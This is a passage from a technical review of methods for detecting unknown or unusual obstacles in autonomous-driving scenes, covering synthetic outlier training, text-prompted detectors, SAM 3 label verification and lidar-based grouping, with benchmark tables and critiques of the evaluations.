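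Detectors also label some known objects "unknown". In NEST, 95–99% of the queries used in training get the "not known" label because most boxes cover no labelled object, so the detector learns to overuse it. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by lowering the "not known" score. Without the correction, mAP on known classes was 7.5 points lower in their validation test, while unknown recall was 0.6 points higher. Tuning for unknown recall alone would therefore favour the uncorrected version, despite its much lower mAP on known classes. In the CODA pictures in *Beyond Known Objects*, PROB's highest-ranked boxes miss clearly visible cars because its scores favour "unknown".

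Pseudo-label methods also benefit on these benchmarks because the VOC training images contain many unlabelled unknown objects from the other 60 COCO classes. OpenImagesRoad removes this advantage, and there OW-DETR++ has only slightly higher unknown recall than OpenDet.

### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

A more direct solution is to train the detector on labelled examples of objects that don't belong on a road. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, make such examples with an image generator. A picture of a sofa on the road can train the detector to draw new boxes, which the artificial outliers in VOS can't do because they exist only inside the classification stage.

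For the SynOE-OD method, ChatGPT listed 90 objects that are unusual in a street scene, from deer and kangaroos to sofas, tyres and cardboard. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then painted them into real driving images, either in place of a known object or onto free road. The main training set has 10,702 front-camera images from nuImages, a dataset related to nuScenes, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 painted ones. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary detectors on this set with one extra class for everything unusual.

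Image generators often fail to paint the requested object, so each result needs checking. Grounding DINO, a text-prompted detector, searches a crop of the image for both the requested object, such as a penguin, and the one it was meant to replace, such as a car. If it finds the penguin, the detected box becomes the label. If it finds a car, the generator has painted another car, and the method restores the original image. If it finds neither, the method drops the label.

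The checks improved the detector's results. Replacing the original boxes with Grounding DINO's raised AP on RoadObstacle from 1.3% to 46.9%. The generator had also drawn another car in place of 1,307 of the 9,952 cars it replaced, and labelling those as unusual objects lowered the detector's AP on cars from 54.7% to 51.0%.

All the results come from tests on real road images with real objects. RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly are the obstacle and anomaly tests of SegmentMeIfYouCan, and Fishyscapes is a third set of unusual objects in street scenes. The OoDIS benchmark adds a separate label for each object in these sets. The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with AP at 0.5 in brackets. These detectors also trained on Cityscapes images with painted objects.

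| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-prompted detector without extra training | 48.5% (77.6%) | 22.7% (33.3%) | 22.7% (33.4%) |
| UGainS, based on pixel uncertainty | 8.1% (11.6%) | 11.7% (17.5%) | 15.6% (24.3%) |
| SynOE-OD with DINO-DETR, small backbone | 48.8% (79.4%) | 26.9% (35.8%) | 35.3% (55.3%) |
| SynOE-OD with DINO-DETR, large backbone | 57.6% (87.5%) | 25.7% (32.1%) | 35.9% (49.5%) |
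| SynOE-OD with Grounding DINO | 55.6% (85.1%) | 29.4% (37.3%) | 39.2% (55.8%) |

RoadAnomaly is the hardest dataset for SynOE-OD. Its pictures come from the web, and some show flocks of sheep, whereas a training image has at most three painted objects. SynOE-OD also does worse on small objects. With the small backbone, its AP on RoadAnomaly was 60.9% for large objects and 3.7% for small ones. The gap was smaller on RoadObstacle (76.3% and 38.7%), where small objects lie alone on the road, much as they do in the training images.

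Ilyas and colleagues also counted individual objects. They compared the small-backbone version, trained on nuImages alone, with VOS and with a detector trained only on known classes. The last has no "unknown" label, so they counted all its boxes as "unknown". LostAndFound is the older dataset of small obstacles on German roads.

| Method | Test set | Objects found | Objects missed | False boxes | Recall | AP |
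|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | RoadObstacle | 142 | 415 | 144 | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Known classes only | RoadAnomaly | 445 | 286 | 6,772 | 60.9% | 2.4% |
| Known classes only | LostAndFound | 553 | 1,375 | 3,932 | 28.7% | 5.4% |
| VOS | RoadObstacle | 16 | 541 | 17 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| VOS | RoadAnomaly | 291 | 440 | 2,359 | 39.8% | 2.2% |
| VOS | LostAndFound | 334 | 1,594 | 921 | 17.3% | 2.1% |
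| SynOE-OD | RoadObstacle | 474 | 83 | 471 | 85.2% | 47.6% |
| SynOE-OD | RoadAnomaly | 419 | 312 | 1,222 | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| SynOE-OD | LostAndFound | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 | 64.6% | 29.8% |

The first three rows show how an ordinary driving detector fails on real roads. It boxed 61% of the objects in RoadAnomaly, all under known labels, so absorption was the larger problem there. On the two sets of small obstacles, it ignored more than 70% of the objects. Training with painted objects helped most with objects the ordinary detector had ignored, raising recall on RoadObstacle from 25.5% to 85.2%. On RoadAnomaly, recall fell slightly, but the boxes now had the right label. Because every box counted as "unknown", the ordinary detector's false boxes probably include many that correctly marked cars.

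SynOE-OD still drew about one false box for every object it found on RoadObstacle, two on LostAndFound and three on RoadAnomaly. It would draw many more false boxes per object found on an ordinary drive, where unusual objects are far rarer.

Training on roads similar to the test roads helps, though not for every detector. LostAndFound and Cityscapes were recorded in the same country with the same camera setup. Adding Cityscapes to the training images raised AP on LostAndFound by 3.3 points with the large backbone and 4.3 with Grounding DINO, but lowered it by 1.3 with the small backbone. Adding BDD100K images as well raised AP by about one more point with the large backbone and Grounding DINO. With Grounding DINO, naming the extra class "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised AP on RoadAnomaly by 5.5 points but lowered it on LostAndFound by 1.7.

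The detector doesn't need to train on a class to find objects of that class. Of the 90 painted classes, 20 also occur in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered AP by at most 1.5 points with the small backbone, and removing 20 others lowered it by less than 1 point. The remaining 70 classes still included dozens of animals and household items, so this shows that a detector trained on painted foxes and goats can find a real sheep. It is weaker evidence that the detector can find objects unlike any of the painted classes.

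Leaving the painted objects in the images without labels did far more harm. When Ilyas and colleagues did this with the same 20 classes, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0% with the small backbone and from 29.3% to 20.1% with Grounding DINO. These drops directly measure, on street scenes, how training with unlabelled objects makes a detector ignore things. The same effect may be present in SynOE-OD's own training, because Ilyas and colleagues dropped traffic cones and barriers from nuImages' list of known classes, so real ones probably appear unlabelled next to the painted objects.

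Detection of known classes got moderately worse, with mAP on nuImages falling from 40.8% to 38.8% in the main comparison. AP fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, but by 0.9 for pedestrians and 0.7 for buses. Bicycles and trailers are rare, and the generator had painted over about a third of them, while leaving every pedestrian and bus in place. An engineer could therefore probably avoid much of the loss by protecting rare classes or painting only on free road. Using a quarter of the painted images lowered mAP by only 0.4 points and still gave an AP of 46.4% on RoadObstacle, compared with 48.7% for the full set.

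Longer training improves detection of known classes but worsens detection of unknown objects. Between the first and fourth pass through the training images, mAP on known classes rose from about 34% to 41% with the small backbone, while AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. A team that stops training when known-class mAP peaks, as is usual, would lose about a quarter of the detector's AP on small obstacles without noticing.

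## Using text-prompted detectors to find or verify unusual objects

SynOE-OD needed a list of 90 unusual objects before it could paint any into training images. A text-prompted detector doesn't need such a list until it runs. It learns from millions of general photographs paired with words, and a user then types the names of the classes to detect. If an engineer types "mattress", the detector can draw a box around a mattress without further training, but the engineer has to think of each object in order to name it.

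### Matching image regions to words

Most text-prompted detectors use a pair of networks such as CLIP. One network turns an image region into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a class name. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and words close together. With $e$ for the region and $t_j$ for the $j$-th name, the detector picks the name with the highest cosine similarity:

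$$\text{label}=\arg\max_j \frac{e\cdot t_j}{\|e\|\,\|t_j\|}$$

Suppose an engineer prompts a detector with the ten BDD100K class names, a mattress lies in the lane, and the closest name is "truck", with a similarity of 0.24. If the threshold is 0.2, the detector labels the mattress a truck, and if it is 0.3, the detector ignores it. This can happen even if the training photographs showed thousands of mattresses, because "mattress" is not in the prompt.

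Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, define an object as unknown if it is missing from the list of prompts, rather than from the training data. They ran seven text-prompted detectors twice on each of 4,952 COCO photographs. The first run used all 80 class names as prompts. For the second, they removed the name of every class labelled in the photograph, so any box the detector still drew was an error.

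The detectors made between 112,923 and 1,485,600 such errors. These counts mean little by themselves because the test had no confidence threshold. The highest is exactly 300 boxes per photograph, which looks like a limit on the detector's output. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes from the first run, only 6–22% of accepted boxes were correct, depending on the detector. Some of the errors were probably boxes on empty background, but the confidence scores clearly failed to separate the errors from correct detections.

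A longer list of names doesn't seem to fix this. When Miller and colleagues added more related class names to image classifiers, the classifiers got worse at naming known classes and at rejecting unknown ones. They also tried decoy prompts made of random letters, such as "braxl", which could match objects that fit no real name. With 100 decoys, one detector's errors fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118 and its mAP fell from 43.0% to 40.1%. Another detector got worse at separating errors from correct boxes. A third, given five random embeddings instead of words, made 99% fewer errors but also lost 43% of its correct boxes.

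### Prompting for an "object"

An engineer could also add one general word to the list and treat its boxes as unknown objects. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* with YOLO-World, a fast text-prompted detector. According to the paper's supplement, the prompt "object" flagged 16.6% of unknown objects in the first stage of M-OWODB, the benchmark of general photographs, compared with 5.9% for "anything", 1.6% for "unknown" and 0.9% for "entity". The detector compares each word with the image separately, so "unknown" matches whatever people tend to photograph and caption with that word, not the objects that the other names leave out.

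On driving images, the prompt "object" flagged only 2.1%. General prompts can also produce too many boxes. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested text-prompted detectors on driving scenes with a list of common classes plus "object that affects traffic" and "others". The detectors tended to box things unrelated to driving, such as the sky, or several parts of one object. Detectors that generate their own class names made the same errors, so the general prompts can't be the only cause.

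### Teaching YOLO-World to flag unknown objects

Li and colleagues keep YOLO-World's own weights fixed and add three things to it.

One method first tunes a text-prompted detector's embeddings of the known class names on driving images. The embedding for "car" starts as the text network's embedding of the word, and training moves it towards the cars in those images. To add a class later, the method freezes the old embeddings and trains a new one, so the detector doesn't lose its ability to detect earlier classes.

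Second, they build an embedding for unknown objects by starting from the word "object" and moving away from the known classes:

$$w_U = w_0-\alpha\,\frac{\bar w}{\|\bar w\|}$$

Here $w_0$ is the embedding of "object", $\bar w$ is the average of the known class embeddings after scaling each to length 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. In a two-dimensional example where $w_0$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the known classes point along (1, 0), $w_U$ is (0.2, 0.8). A car at (0.9, 0.44) has a similarity of 0.89 to "object" but only 0.64 to $w_U$. For a mattress at (0.3, 0.95), the similarity rises from 0.94 to almost 1. The detector therefore draws fewer duplicate boxes on cars when it uses $w_U$.

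The third addition, Multi-Scale Contrastive Anchor Learning (MSCAL), deals with unknown objects that resemble a known class. For each known class $i$, a small network maps the image features into a separate space with one reference vector $\mu_i$, the class anchor. (It has nothing to do with Faster R-CNN's anchor boxes.) At a single image scale, the training loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|Z_i^+|}\sum_{z\in Z_i^+}\log\frac{e^{\mu_i\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_{z'\in Z_i}e^{\mu_i\cdot z'/\tau}}$$

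$Z_i$ contains the features at all image positions, and $Z_i^+$ contains only those on objects of class $i$. $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates these from the rest. Training pulls features of class $i$ towards the anchor and pushes those of other classes and background away. The full method does this at several scales, so near and distant cars both end up close to the "car" anchor. At test time, the score $S(z)=-\max_i \mu_i\cdot z$ is high for a region far from every anchor. The detector labels a region "unknown" if it best matches $w_U$, or if it matches a known class but has a high $S$.

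To test a detector on driving images, Li and colleagues split 23 nuImages classes into three stages. The detector learns ten kinds of vehicle in the first stage, when pedestrians and obstacles count as unknown. It learns pedestrians in the second stage, leaving cones, barriers, debris, animals and a few other obstacle classes unknown.

| Detector | Unknown recall, stage 1 | Unknown recall, stage 2 | A-OSE, stage 1 | mAP on known classes, stage 1 |
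|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2,897 | 25.1% |
| OrthogonalDet | 1.4% | 0.0% | 223 | 22.4% |
| YOLO-World with "object" | 2.1% | 3.2% | 12,316 | 21.8% |
| Tuned embeddings and $w_U$ | 24.5% | 24.0% | 18,241 | 30.0% |
| Tuned embeddings, "object" and MSCAL | 28.8% | 24.7% | 1,653 | 28.2% |
| Full method | 45.5% | 40.8% | 1,724 | 28.1% |

Tuning the embeddings alone makes absorption worse, probably because the detector then draws more boxes of every kind. MSCAL removes about 90% of these errors and turns many of them into correct "unknown" labels. OrthogonalDet has an even lower A-OSE, but only because it detects almost nothing except vehicles.

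The paper lists 71,770 pedestrians and obstacles among its test objects. If the first stage includes them all, the full method absorbs about 2% and ignores roughly half. Nearly half of these objects are pedestrians, so the result is weak evidence about debris. The paper also doesn't report precision for unknown objects, so the number of false alarms is unclear.

### OpenAD

OpenAD, published by Xia and colleagues at NeurIPS 2025, is a more varied road test, with 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets: Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo. Each scene contains at least one unusual object that the original dataset left unlabelled. The scenes contain 6,597 newly labelled objects and 13,164 common ones, in 206 classes. The newly labelled objects include cement blocks, open manholes and tangled wires, as well as unusual forms of known things, such as a bicycle hanging from the back of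 a car.

A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, helped with two labelling steps. It first searched the datasets' validation and test images for unusual scenes, and people filtered its choices and drew boxes around the objects. It then named the object in each box, and people checked the names. Xia and colleagues compared GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and InternVL 1.5 on 30 hard images and chose InternVL. Drawing a closed box around the object worked better than pointing at it with an arrow.

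With the final prompt, about 90% of the names were right before correction. The models had trouble with open manholes and fallen wires, often naming something nearby instead, and asking them to reconsider didn't reliably help. Searching camera images can find a cable lying flat on the road, which CODA's lidar search would discard along with the ground. But OpenAD probably lacks objects that the language model missed.

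In OpenAD, a 2D box is correct only if its position and name are close enough to the label's. CLIP's text network compares the two names, so "concrete block" can count as "cement block". AP averages over three similarity thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) as well as the usual IoU thresholds. For 3D boxes, OpenAD replaces IoU with the distance between box centres, using thresholds from 0.5 to 4 metres. Xia and colleagues also report average recall (AR) at a similarity of 0.9, separately for classes that nuScenes detectors learned (seen) and for all others (unseen).

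| Detector | AP | AR, seen, nuScenes | AR, unseen, nuScenes | AR, seen, other datasets | AR, unseen, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D: YOLO-World | 10.2% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 20.6% | 7.3% |
| 2D: Grounding DINO | 8.5% | 20.5% | 4.2% | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| 2D: Co-DETR, specialised | 16.2% | 45.4% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| 2D: YOLO-World and Co-DETR | 16.9% | 46.7% | 10.1% | 30.4% | 7.2% |
| 3D: YOLO-World with converter | 15.5% | 30.0% | 12.7% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
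| 3D: BEVFusion, specialised | 15.6% | 59.9% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| 3D: YOLO-World and BEVFusion | 16.2% | 62.7% | 12.1% | 35.6% | 13.6% |

The specialised detectors, trained only on nuScenes, are much better at detecting common classes in nuScenes scenes. Much of that lead disappears on the other datasets, where the text-prompted detector outperforms BEVFusion in 3D. The 3D version of YOLO-World adds a small network that uses lidar to convert its 2D boxes into 3D ones. Without lidar, its overall AR falls from 36.1% to 13.9%.

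The zeros for unseen classes come almost entirely from the scoring rule. Co-DETR can output only nuScenes class names, so a perfect box around a cement block still fails if its label is "barrier". The zeros therefore don't show whether Co-DETR mistook the block for a known class or missed it. For the same reason, a detector that correctly labels the block "unknown" is unlikely to get credit. OpenAD tests whether a detector can name unusual objects, which is harder than flagging them.

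The text-prompted detectors' recall on unseen classes may be partly due to their prompts. Xia and colleagues prompted them with the common classes of all five datasets, including some that are unseen for a nuScenes detector, so a text-prompted detector could find such an object because the prompt named it.

Combining the two kinds of detector keeps most of the strengths of both. Xia and colleagues put the detectors' confidence scores on a common scale and remove duplicate boxes that overlap and have similar names. The combined 2D detector has an overall AR of 34.4%, compared with 27.8% for Co-DETR alone, but AP rises by less than a point. An engineer using this method would detect more unusual objects but still get many false boxes.

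### Verifying labels with SAM 3

A text-prompted detector can help find an unusual object, such as a deer, even if nobody thinks to search for it by name. It can check whether an object that another detector called a pedestrian really is one. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3 for this check.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a DETR-like detector that takes a short phrase and outlines every matching object. It splits its score in two:

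$$\text{score}=P(\text{phrase fits something in the image})\times P(\text{region matches}\mid\text{it does})$$

SAM 3 scores each detection by multiplying two factors: the probability that the prompted object is anywhere in the image, and the probability that the detection matches the prompt if it is. If the prompt is "pedestrian" and the image has none, the first factor should be low. With 0.05 for the first factor and 0.9 for the second, a deer that looks somewhat like a person scores only 0.045. The training data include hard negatives, which are plausible phrases for things that are not in the image. A verifier must correctly judge whether the prompted object is present, and in a smaller training run, adding 30 hard negatives per image raised a measure of this ability from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

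SAM3-O2D2 works on the output of any detector and needs no training:

1. The ordinary detector draws its boxes and labels them.
2. SAM 3 searches the whole image once for each class name among those labels.
3. A box passes if SAM 3 finds the same class with an IoU of at least 0.2 and a high enough confidence. Otherwise, the method flags the box as unknown.

The next table compares it with RONIN, which uses an image generator to repaint each box as the predicted class and then measures how much the object changed. The BDD100K rows come from the photograph benchmark. The smaller version contains the first 200 BDD100K images and the first 400 photographs from each of the other sources. All tests used Deformable DETR as the ordinary detector.

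| Test | SAM3-O2D2, AUROC | SAM3-O2D2, FPR95 | RONIN, AUROC | RONIN, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K and COCO, smaller version | 98.5% | 4.6% | 92.9% | 26.0% |
| BDD100K and OpenImages, smaller version | 98.4% | 5.0% | 91.9% | 23.3% |
| BDD100K and COCO, full | 98.0% | 5.3% | 78.4% | 57.9% |
| BDD100K and OpenImages, full | 98.5% | 3.3% | 83.9% | 44.4% |
| VOC classes, known and unknown objects in the same COCO photographs | 94.1% | 16.2% | 81.7% | 51.2% |

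These results are better than those of checks that use the detector's own features, such as PLUM, which had an average AUROC of 94.4% with Deformable DETR on BDD100K. But verification is easier on the photograph benchmark than it would be on a road. A photograph of a camel contains no pedestrians, so SAM 3 can reject the label "pedestrian" by judging the image as a whole. Görnhardt and colleagues got their best BDD100K results without requiring SAM 3's detection to overlap the box, so a pedestrian anywhere in the image would confirm a "pedestrian" label. In traffic, that rule would accept a deer labelled "pedestrian" whenever a real pedestrian was in view.

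The test in the last row of the table removes this advantage, though only on general photographs. FPR95 rises to 16.2%, and dropping the overlap requirement raises it further, to 20.6%, instead of lowering it. No similar result exists for road scenes. With VOC and COCO, FPR95 was also higher for small objects (21.7%) than for large ones (3.7%), and most objects in road scenes are small.

Görnhardt and colleagues examined the failures on VOC and COCO, not BDD100K. At the usual cut-off, the method rejected 5% of the boxes in the known test set. Mistakes by the ordinary detector, such as a wrong label or a box with no object in it, made up 4.73 of those 5 percentage points. The other 0.27 points were correct detections that SAM 3 failed to confirm, such as an armchair it didn't accept as a "chair".

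The method accepted 6.6% of the boxes it should have rejected. Some of these were labelling errors in the benchmark, like a real bottle in a photograph that supposedly contained no known objects. Others were mistakes by both models, such as when the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant" and SAM 3 confirmed the label.

SAM3-O2D2's check takes about 0.1 seconds per photograph on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, not counting the time the ordinary detector takes. Processing the image takes 63 milliseconds, and searching for one, two or three classes adds 36, 49 or 53 milliseconds, respectively. RONIN needs at least 0.48 seconds. For one class, SAM3-O2D2 needs 4.3 trillion arithmetic operations and RONIN needs 32.2 trillion.

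The average number of classes to check per image would probably be higher on a road, because a street scene can easily contain cars, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. In the benchmark's photographs, the detector usually reports one class or none. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest checking at most three classes per image, those with the lowest average confidence, and accepting the rest without a check. This limits the number of checks, but it could let through the most confident mistakes, such as a deer labelled "pedestrian" with a score of 0.95.

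### Objects that appeared in the pretraining data

SAM 3's training data include 5.2 million images with 4 million different phrases, almost certainly including camels and deer. If so, a camel is unknown to a BDD100K detector but not to the SAM 3 model that verifies it. YOLO-World raises the same issue, because its developers removed photographs that overlap with COCO from part of its training data, but other photographs can still show the same classes. An extended version of YOLO-World flagged 73.5% of unknown objects in the first stage of M-OWODB, compared with 24.6% for OrthogonalDet. OrthogonalDet started from a network trained on ImageNet, so the comparison mixes the effects of method and training data.

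This exposure is useful in a car, where it doesn't matter whether the model learned to recognise a deer from web photographs or road images. But the result is poor evidence about objects that were missing from the training data, because even a model trained on as much data as SAM 3 does better with familiar kinds of object. SAM 3's AP is 56.4% on COCO but 15.2% on RF100-VL, a collection of specialised datasets with unusual class names. Training on ten examples per class raises the RF100-VL figure to 36.5%. Carion and colleagues also left food and drink out of SAM 3's training and found that results on food images improved as they added such data back.

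A fair test of whether a car can handle objects missing from its class list would use road images that contain both known and unknown objects, with prompts that name only the known classes. Miller and colleagues' test removes the names of both from the prompts, so it doesn't show whether a real pedestrian nearby makes the detector more likely to label a deer as a pedestrian. OpenAD's developers keep most of its class names secret, which stops anyone from copying them into the prompts. But the images come from public datasets, so they could end up in the training data of later models.

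Testing whether a method finds truly new objects is harder. A developer could remove every animal from the training data and then test on animals, as Carion and colleagues did with food, but few teams can afford to retrain the model. Other teams can compare methods that share one pretrained model. In the nuImages test, YOLO-World flagged 2.1% of unknown objects with the prompt "object" and 45.5% with Li and colleagues' additions. Both versions had the same web training, so the gain must come from the additions and the driving images used to train them. Researchers could also build objects that exist nowhere else and photograph them on a road after the model's release.

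## Finding unknown obstacles in 3D

Lidar measures distances directly, so a program can use it to find a solid object standing above the road, such as a mattress, without knowing the object's class. A camera image doesn't directly record the space an object takes up, so a camera detector has to infer from appearance whether a patch of pixels is an object.

Suppose a lidar sits 1.8 metres above a flat road, and one of its beams points down and reaches the road 30 metres ahead. If a mattress 30 cm thick lies 27 metres ahead, the beam is still 18 cm above the road there, so it hits the mattress, and the measured distance is 3 metres shorter than it would be on an empty road. A sofa or a deer in the same place would give the same result.

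### From points to boxes

The general procedure has three steps:

1. **Remove the ground.** The program estimates the road surface, for example by fitting a plane, and deletes all points within a set height of it.
2. **Group the remaining points.** A common algorithm, DBSCAN, links points that lie within a set distance of each other and discards isolated ones.
3. **Fit a box.** The smallest upright box around each group gives the obstacle's position and size.

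These boxes also cover cars, hedges and buildings, so the program still has to separate unknown objects from familiar ones. CODA, which used a similar procedure to search for unusual scenes, did this afterwards with camera images. *ElC-OIS* (2023) first uses a network to label the points that belong to known classes, then groups the remaining points. According to the paper, a learned objectness score can overfit to the known objects in the training data. A fixed grouping rule avoids this risk.

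### Low, distant and harmless objects

Removing the ground can also remove low debris. If the program deletes everything within 20 cm of the fitted plane, it also deletes a plank lying on the road. A 5 cm limit would keep the plank, but also any part of the road more than 5 cm from the plane. If the road's gradient is 2 percentage points steeper than the plane's, the road is 60 cm above the plane after 30 metres. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) write in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that ground removal is often sensitive to its settings and misses many smaller objects.

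Distant objects return few lidar points. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) used a lidar with 128 beams spread over 45 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 12 cm apart vertically at 20 metres, 31 cm at 50 metres and 62 cm at 100 metres, where a box 30 cm high could lie between two beams.

Tests often leave out the hardest of these objects. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled objects up to 150 metres away but score only those within 50 metres that have at least five points. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. The nuScenes test also excludes objects with no lidar or radar return, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

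Shape and position also don't show whether an object is dangerous. A plastic bag can produce the same kind of group of points as a rock, and spray or falling snow can reflect laser light. DriveOSS counts garbage bags and foam blocks as unknown objects, so a method gets credit for flagging them. Its annotators marked noisy returns "unlabeled", and the evaluation ignores those points. If these include spray, a method could flag the spray from every lorry without lowering its score.

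### Learning which points belong together

In *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to improve the grouping step. Their Open-Set Instance Segmentation network (OSIS) takes five lidar sweeps, seen from above, detects known objects and computes an embedding for every point. Training makes the embeddings similar for points on the same object and different for points on different objects, whatever their class.

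OSIS compares each point's embedding with those of the detected known objects and the road. If none matches better than a learned cut-off, the point is unknown. DBSCAN then groups the unknown points using a distance that combines location $x$ and embedding $\phi$:

$$d_{ij}^2=\beta\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2+(1-\beta)\,\|\phi_i-\phi_j\|^2$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and two points lie 0.4 metres apart. If both are on a fallen ladder and their embeddings differ by 0.2, their combined distance is 0.32, so a linking limit of 0.5 joins them. If one is on the ladder and the other on a kerb, and their embeddings differ by 2, the combined distance is 1.44 and the same limit separates them.

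Wong and colleagues used the TOR4D dataset, which comes from North American cities and has four labelled classes: vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. Its test scenes contain 10,127 labelled unknown objects. A second dataset, Rare4D, has 289 rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses. OSIS found 71.3% of the unknown objects in TOR4D and 66.5% of those in Rare4D, with an IoU above 0.5. A simpler method, which labelled points and then grouped them only by location, found 54.8% and 53.7%.

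Another experiment isolated the grouping step by using human labels to remove all known points. Grouping the remaining points by location found only 63.9% of the unknown objects, compared with 75.8% for embeddings alone and 79.6% for the two combined. A program that relies only on distances between points can therefore miss more than a third of the unknown objects, even if it recognises every known point correctly.

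Wong and colleagues didn't measure precision, because their annotators labelled only objects that could be removed and left out things such as flags attached to buildings, so the number of false obstacles is unknown. OSIS also had an advantage because every point outside the four classes served as an example of "unknown" during training. Nekrasov and colleagues object that such methods depend on unlabelled unknown objects in the training scenes and may not work on other objects. The modest drop on Rare4D, which wasn't used in training, is some evidence against this, though TOR4D may contain similar objects.

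*Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) uses uncertainty to find unknown objects. Its network estimates the evidence for each known class, and training encourages high uncertainty in unknown regions.

### Using lidar to train a camera detector

Lidar can also help a car that has only cameras, if the developers have lidar recordings for training. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents OS-Det3D, a two-stage method that uses lidar to make pseudo-labels.

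In the first stage, a lidar network learns to draw 3D boxes from labelled examples of the known classes. So that it doesn't treat unlabelled objects as background, the network also learns an objectness score that depends on how well a box fits:

$$s_{\text{obj}}=\sqrt{s_{\text{centre}}\cdot s_{\text{scale}}}$$

The centre score and the scale score both equal 1 for a perfect box and fall towards 0 as the errors grow. The scale score covers the box's size and heading. A box with a centre score of 0.78 and a scale score of 0.67 has an objectness of 0.72. The method discards boxes that overlap labelled objects and keeps the best 30.

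The second stage selects the boxes that look least like known classes to the camera detector:

$$s_{\text{select}}=s_{\text{obj}}\,(1-s_{\text{feature}})$$

Here $s_{\text{feature}}$ is the average strength of the camera detector's features at the same place, which tends to be high for known or similar objects. A box with an objectness of 0.8 and a feature strength of 0.7 scores 0.24. One with an objectness of 0.6 and a feature strength of 0.1 scores 0.54, so it is more likely to be among the final ten. These ten boxes become pseudo-labels for unknown objects. The camera detector trains on them together with the human labels, and it needs no lidar once trained.

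He and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes, first with cars, pedestrians and bicycles as the known classes, then with barriers and construction vehicles added. Like OpenAD, nuScenes matches 3D boxes by the distance between their centres. At the loosest limit of 4 metres, a box centred 3 metres from a traffic cone still counts as detecting it.

| Source of labels for unknown objects | Average recall, 3 known classes | AP, 3 known classes | Average recall, 5 known classes | AP, 5 known classes |
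|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class-free lidar detector | 16.7% | 0.7% | 25.9% | 1.4% |
| OS-Det3D | 23.2% | 0.7% | 31.8% | 4.2% |
| People | 52.5% | 20.5% | 52.3% | 42.6% |

OS-Det3D finds a fair number of unknown objects, but its very low AP means that false boxes often score higher than correct ones. Results improve with more known classes. He and colleagues expected this because the lidar network learns from more varied shapes. But adding known classes also removed barriers and construction vehicles from the unknown objects, so the two tests differ in difficulty. Most of the remaining unknown classes are ordinary traffic objects, such as trucks, buses and cones.

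On KITTI, where vans and trucks were the unknown objects, He and colleagues compared the lidar network alone with older methods. The network found 74.4% of the unknown objects, while MLUC, a lidar detector from 2021, found 50.0% and OSIS found 31.0%. The network's AP was 3.0%, below MLUC's 9.7%. It rose to 33.2% after the evaluators deleted every box that overlapped a labelled known object. That step uses the test set's human labels, which a car on the road doesn't have, so the 33.2% can't be fairly compared with MLUC's score.

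### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

According to *DDStereo* (2026), most 3D research on new objects uses text-prompted detectors, and few methods search for unknown objects without being given class names. OpenAD's 3D results showed that text-prompted detectors also benefit from depth. *DDStereo* looks for road anomalies with a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two views.

*Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) projects object outlines from SAM, a predecessor of SAM 3, into the lidar points to make training boxes. SAM often outlines fragments of objects, so the method uses 3D distances to remove redundant outlines. In indoor scenes, the detector found 78.8% of objects from new classes, compared with 65.3% for the best ordinary detector.

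The outdoor evidence is much weaker. Liu and colleagues trained their detector only on cars from KITTI and tested it on cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. It reached 66.8% AP, compared with 65.7% for the next-best detector. Cars greatly outnumber the other two classes, so this AP is a poor measure of how well the detector finds new classes. They note that outdoor objects have far fewer points than indoor ones and that background dominates the scene.

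Box-level rejection also exists for lidar. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) leaves a lidar detector unchanged and trains a small network to match each box's features to CLIP's embedding of a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." A box that matches none of the known classes well is labeled unknown. The tests use nine nuScenes classes that detectors usually don't learn, and the training scenes contain none of those objects.

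With one version of the detector, ALOOD had the best AUROC, but an older method had a better FPR95. The older method trains on known objects stretched or shrunk to unusual sizes, and Kösel and colleagues think this suits the many small unknown objects in nuScenes. With another version, ALOOD was clearly better.

### Counting points and counting objects

Many lidar tests require a score for every point instead of a box for every object. Like pixel scores, point-level scores give the most weight to large objects. They also give more weight to objects near the car, because the number of points on a surface falls roughly with the square of its distance. A chair with 500 points at 10 metres has about 20 at 50 metres.

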